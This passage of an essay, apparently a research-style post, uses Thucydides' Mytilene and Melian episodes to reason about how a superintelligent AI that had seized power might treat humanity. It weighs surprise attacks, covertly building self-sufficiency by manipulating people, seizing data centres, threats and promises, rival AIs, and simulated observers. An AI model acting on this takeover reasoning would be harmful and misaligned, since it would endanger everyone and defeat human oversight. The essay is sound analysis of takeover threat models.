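The AI might also keep its promises whether or not it gains from them, because it was trained to or because it altered itself to do so. This would be the best support, if people could check it. But a dishonest AI could gain 8 points by faking the evidence, and would probably be better at faking it than people would be at checking it.

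### Attacking without warning

People can't surrender to an enemy they don't know about. A surprise attack would leave no siege to shorten, and neither threats nor promises would be any use to the AI. Suppose that such an attack carried a 5 per cent risk of defeat:

Surprise attack: 0.95 × 100 = 95

This is worse than a fight in which people believe the AI's terms, but better than one in which they expect to die. So an AI that can't convince people it will keep its promises has more reason to strike without warning. A way to make those promises credible would remove some of that reason.

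The Athenians tried to surprise Mytilene during the festival of Apollo, but failed because one man took a merchant ship there and warned the city. An AI would have to hide far larger preparations. Cotra thinks it might become self-sufficient partly in secret, by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed, but any of them could give it away. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that a weaker AI may well have tried and failed to destroy humanity before a stronger one appeared, which would put people on their guard. They might still not act, just as the Athenians at first didn't believe the warnings about Mytilene.

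An AI could use surprise to disable weapons and seize data centres without killing people. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt observed that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those who carry them out. Other readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and need the outside world to trade with them, whereas an AI might need neither. They are right about a self-sufficient AI, but one that still needed workers would be more like a coup leader.

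A secret massacre also couldn't serve as the warning Cleon wanted, which depended on every ally knowing who would have killed the Mytileneans and why. If people died of a plague and nobody knew that an AI had made it, the survivors wouldn't learn to obey the AI.

### When rivals are watching

Once an AI dominates humanity, it may still have to consider other AIs. Thompson thinks this could help people, because if they could move to the territory of a less greedy AI, each AI would have to take less from its own people to keep them. But this assumes that people can move and that the AIs want what people produce. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that Europe's colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples. Rival AIs could likewise compete for land and leave people with nowhere to go.

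The Melians argued that even Athens should respect fairness, because it might one day be weak and need fairness itself. An AI with strong rivals would have some reason to agree. It could lose a later war and want mercy from the winner, who might remember how it had treated humanity.

But the onlookers a victor most wants to please may not want mercy. The Plataeans told the Spartans that the Greeks regarded Sparta as a model of good conduct, and that it would be hard "to wipe away the infamy of the deed" if Sparta killed men who had surrendered. The Thebans, Sparta's allies and Plataea's old enemies, then asked for the Plataeans to die. The Spartans killed at least two hundred Plataeans, along with twenty-five Athenians. Thucydides says they did this mainly to please the Thebans, whom they thought useful in the war.

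An AI's rivals might similarly prefer humanity gone, for instance to take its land, or they might want to know whether the AI keeps its word. If the AI had promised to spare people and then killed them, a rival would have reason to distrust it. But the rival might also reason that the AI had broken its promise only because people couldn't retaliate, and that it would be more careful with an equal. The Athenian envoys at Melos made a similar distinction when they said that justice is at issue only between equals.

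By the same reasoning, kindness to people who could not retaliate would be good evidence of honesty, because the AI would have no other obvious reason for it. A dishonest AI might imitate this kindness, since it would give up so little by sparing people. That possibility would make the kindness weaker evidence for the rival, but the people would survive whether or not the AI was honest.

Rivals would also make survivors more dangerous. After the Athenians took Mytilene's walls and fleet, the city did not revolt again until the Chians arrived with ships. Humans might likewise be harmless to a dominant AI until a rival offered them weapons or used their labour. So rivals strengthen Cleon's argument about surviving enemies as well as his argument about deterrence.

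### When nobody is watching

Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, when people would be "worse than useless" for any physical task and every country would rely on a wholly automated military. She writes that taking over would then be trivial for AIs that wanted to. An AI that had taken over and had no rivals would have nobody to deter. It would not need anyone to surrender, because resistance would barely hinder it, and it would lose no revenue by killing people.

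Most of what Cleon and Diodotus said therefore doesn't apply. Cleon could still warn that survivors might build another AI. Diodotus could answer, as he did in Athens, that it is better to watch people closely beforehand than to punish them afterwards. Athens did this badly, but an AI could do it very well, because even several AI guards for each person would use little of its resources. The AI could also take away computers and chip factories, as the Athenians took Mytilene's walls and ships. Without chips, people would be far weaker relative to a superintelligence than Mytilene was relative to Athens.

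Fear of survivors is therefore a weak reason for such an AI to kill everyone, but it might be enough if the AI had no reason to spare them. Suppose guarding the survivors and the small remaining danger from them would together reduce its resources by a billionth. An AI that didn't care about people would kill them to save that billionth, but one that valued their survival at two billionths of its resources would let them live. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI cares about people slightly or not at all, and neither Athenian speaker helps us predict that.

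The colonists on Melos suggest another danger. Thucydides leaves it unclear whether Athens killed the men for their land, but an AI might well want the Earth's surface for its own industry and, like the colonists, have no use for the previous inhabitants. Greater obedience would not protect people from an AI that wanted their land. They would need it to leave them some of that land or build them somewhere else to live.

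Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to do less damage, and argues that the worse the damage was, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would also need something to pay with. The Melians could at least offer tribute. It is hard to think what people could offer an AI that could make better versions of everything they made.

An impatient AI would be especially dangerous at this stage, because it would not want to delay its industry by even the month or so that sparing people might take. Impatience could have helped people earlier, but only while they still had something to trade. Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to be more willing to accept deals from people and less interested in a long struggle for power.

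The AI might also be unsure whether anyone was watching. Christiano suggested that people who had kept control of their own world might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. Sparing people would take so little that even a slight suspicion of this might give an AI enough reason to do it, even after an apparently complete victory. Soares finds arguments of this kind implausible. Another difficulty is that there might be several hidden observers, some of whom might reward the AI for something other than leaving people alone. One of Greenblatt's readers compared this difficulty to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God in case he exists.

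### Would a superintelligence reason like a city?

The Athenian assembly was made up of thousands of men who could vote in anger one day and regret it the next. Cleon relied on that anger to win support for the killing. A superintelligence might have no anger, and no second assembly to reverse its decision. It might also be able to rewrite itself so that it would carry out a threat or keep a promise whatever happened, which no Greek city could do. This would make both promises of mercy and threats of massacre credible, provided that other people could see the change.

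Thompson thinks the psychology matters less than this suggests, because an AI with any goal will do better if it doesn't waste resources. This seems right for an AI that consistently pursues one goal, since killing people would lose their labour in jobs like mining zinc, whatever the AI thinks of them. But an AI might have less orderly values. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that AIs trained on human culture could come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without caring about humans in particular, and says they would treat "octopus people" the same way. Such an AI would leave people alone even if every calculation here favoured killing them. Another AI might have an equally stubborn preference for something that left no room for people.

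Goldstein's reason for leaving out AIs vastly stronger than humanity is also a good reason not to apply the example of the 8 points to an AI that can't lose. That reason doesn't apply to surviving enemies or the value of land, which the AI could consider without bargaining with anyone.

The two episodes are more useful as a source of assumptions to check than as evidence of how likely a superintelligence is to do anything, because they come from a single war and Thucydides chose to write about them at length. Even as a source of assumptions, they don't cover the case of an unwatched AI that needs no one, since nobody in the war was ever in that position. Athens could do without the people of Melos, but it still needed its allies, who supplied nearly half of the soldiers it sent there.
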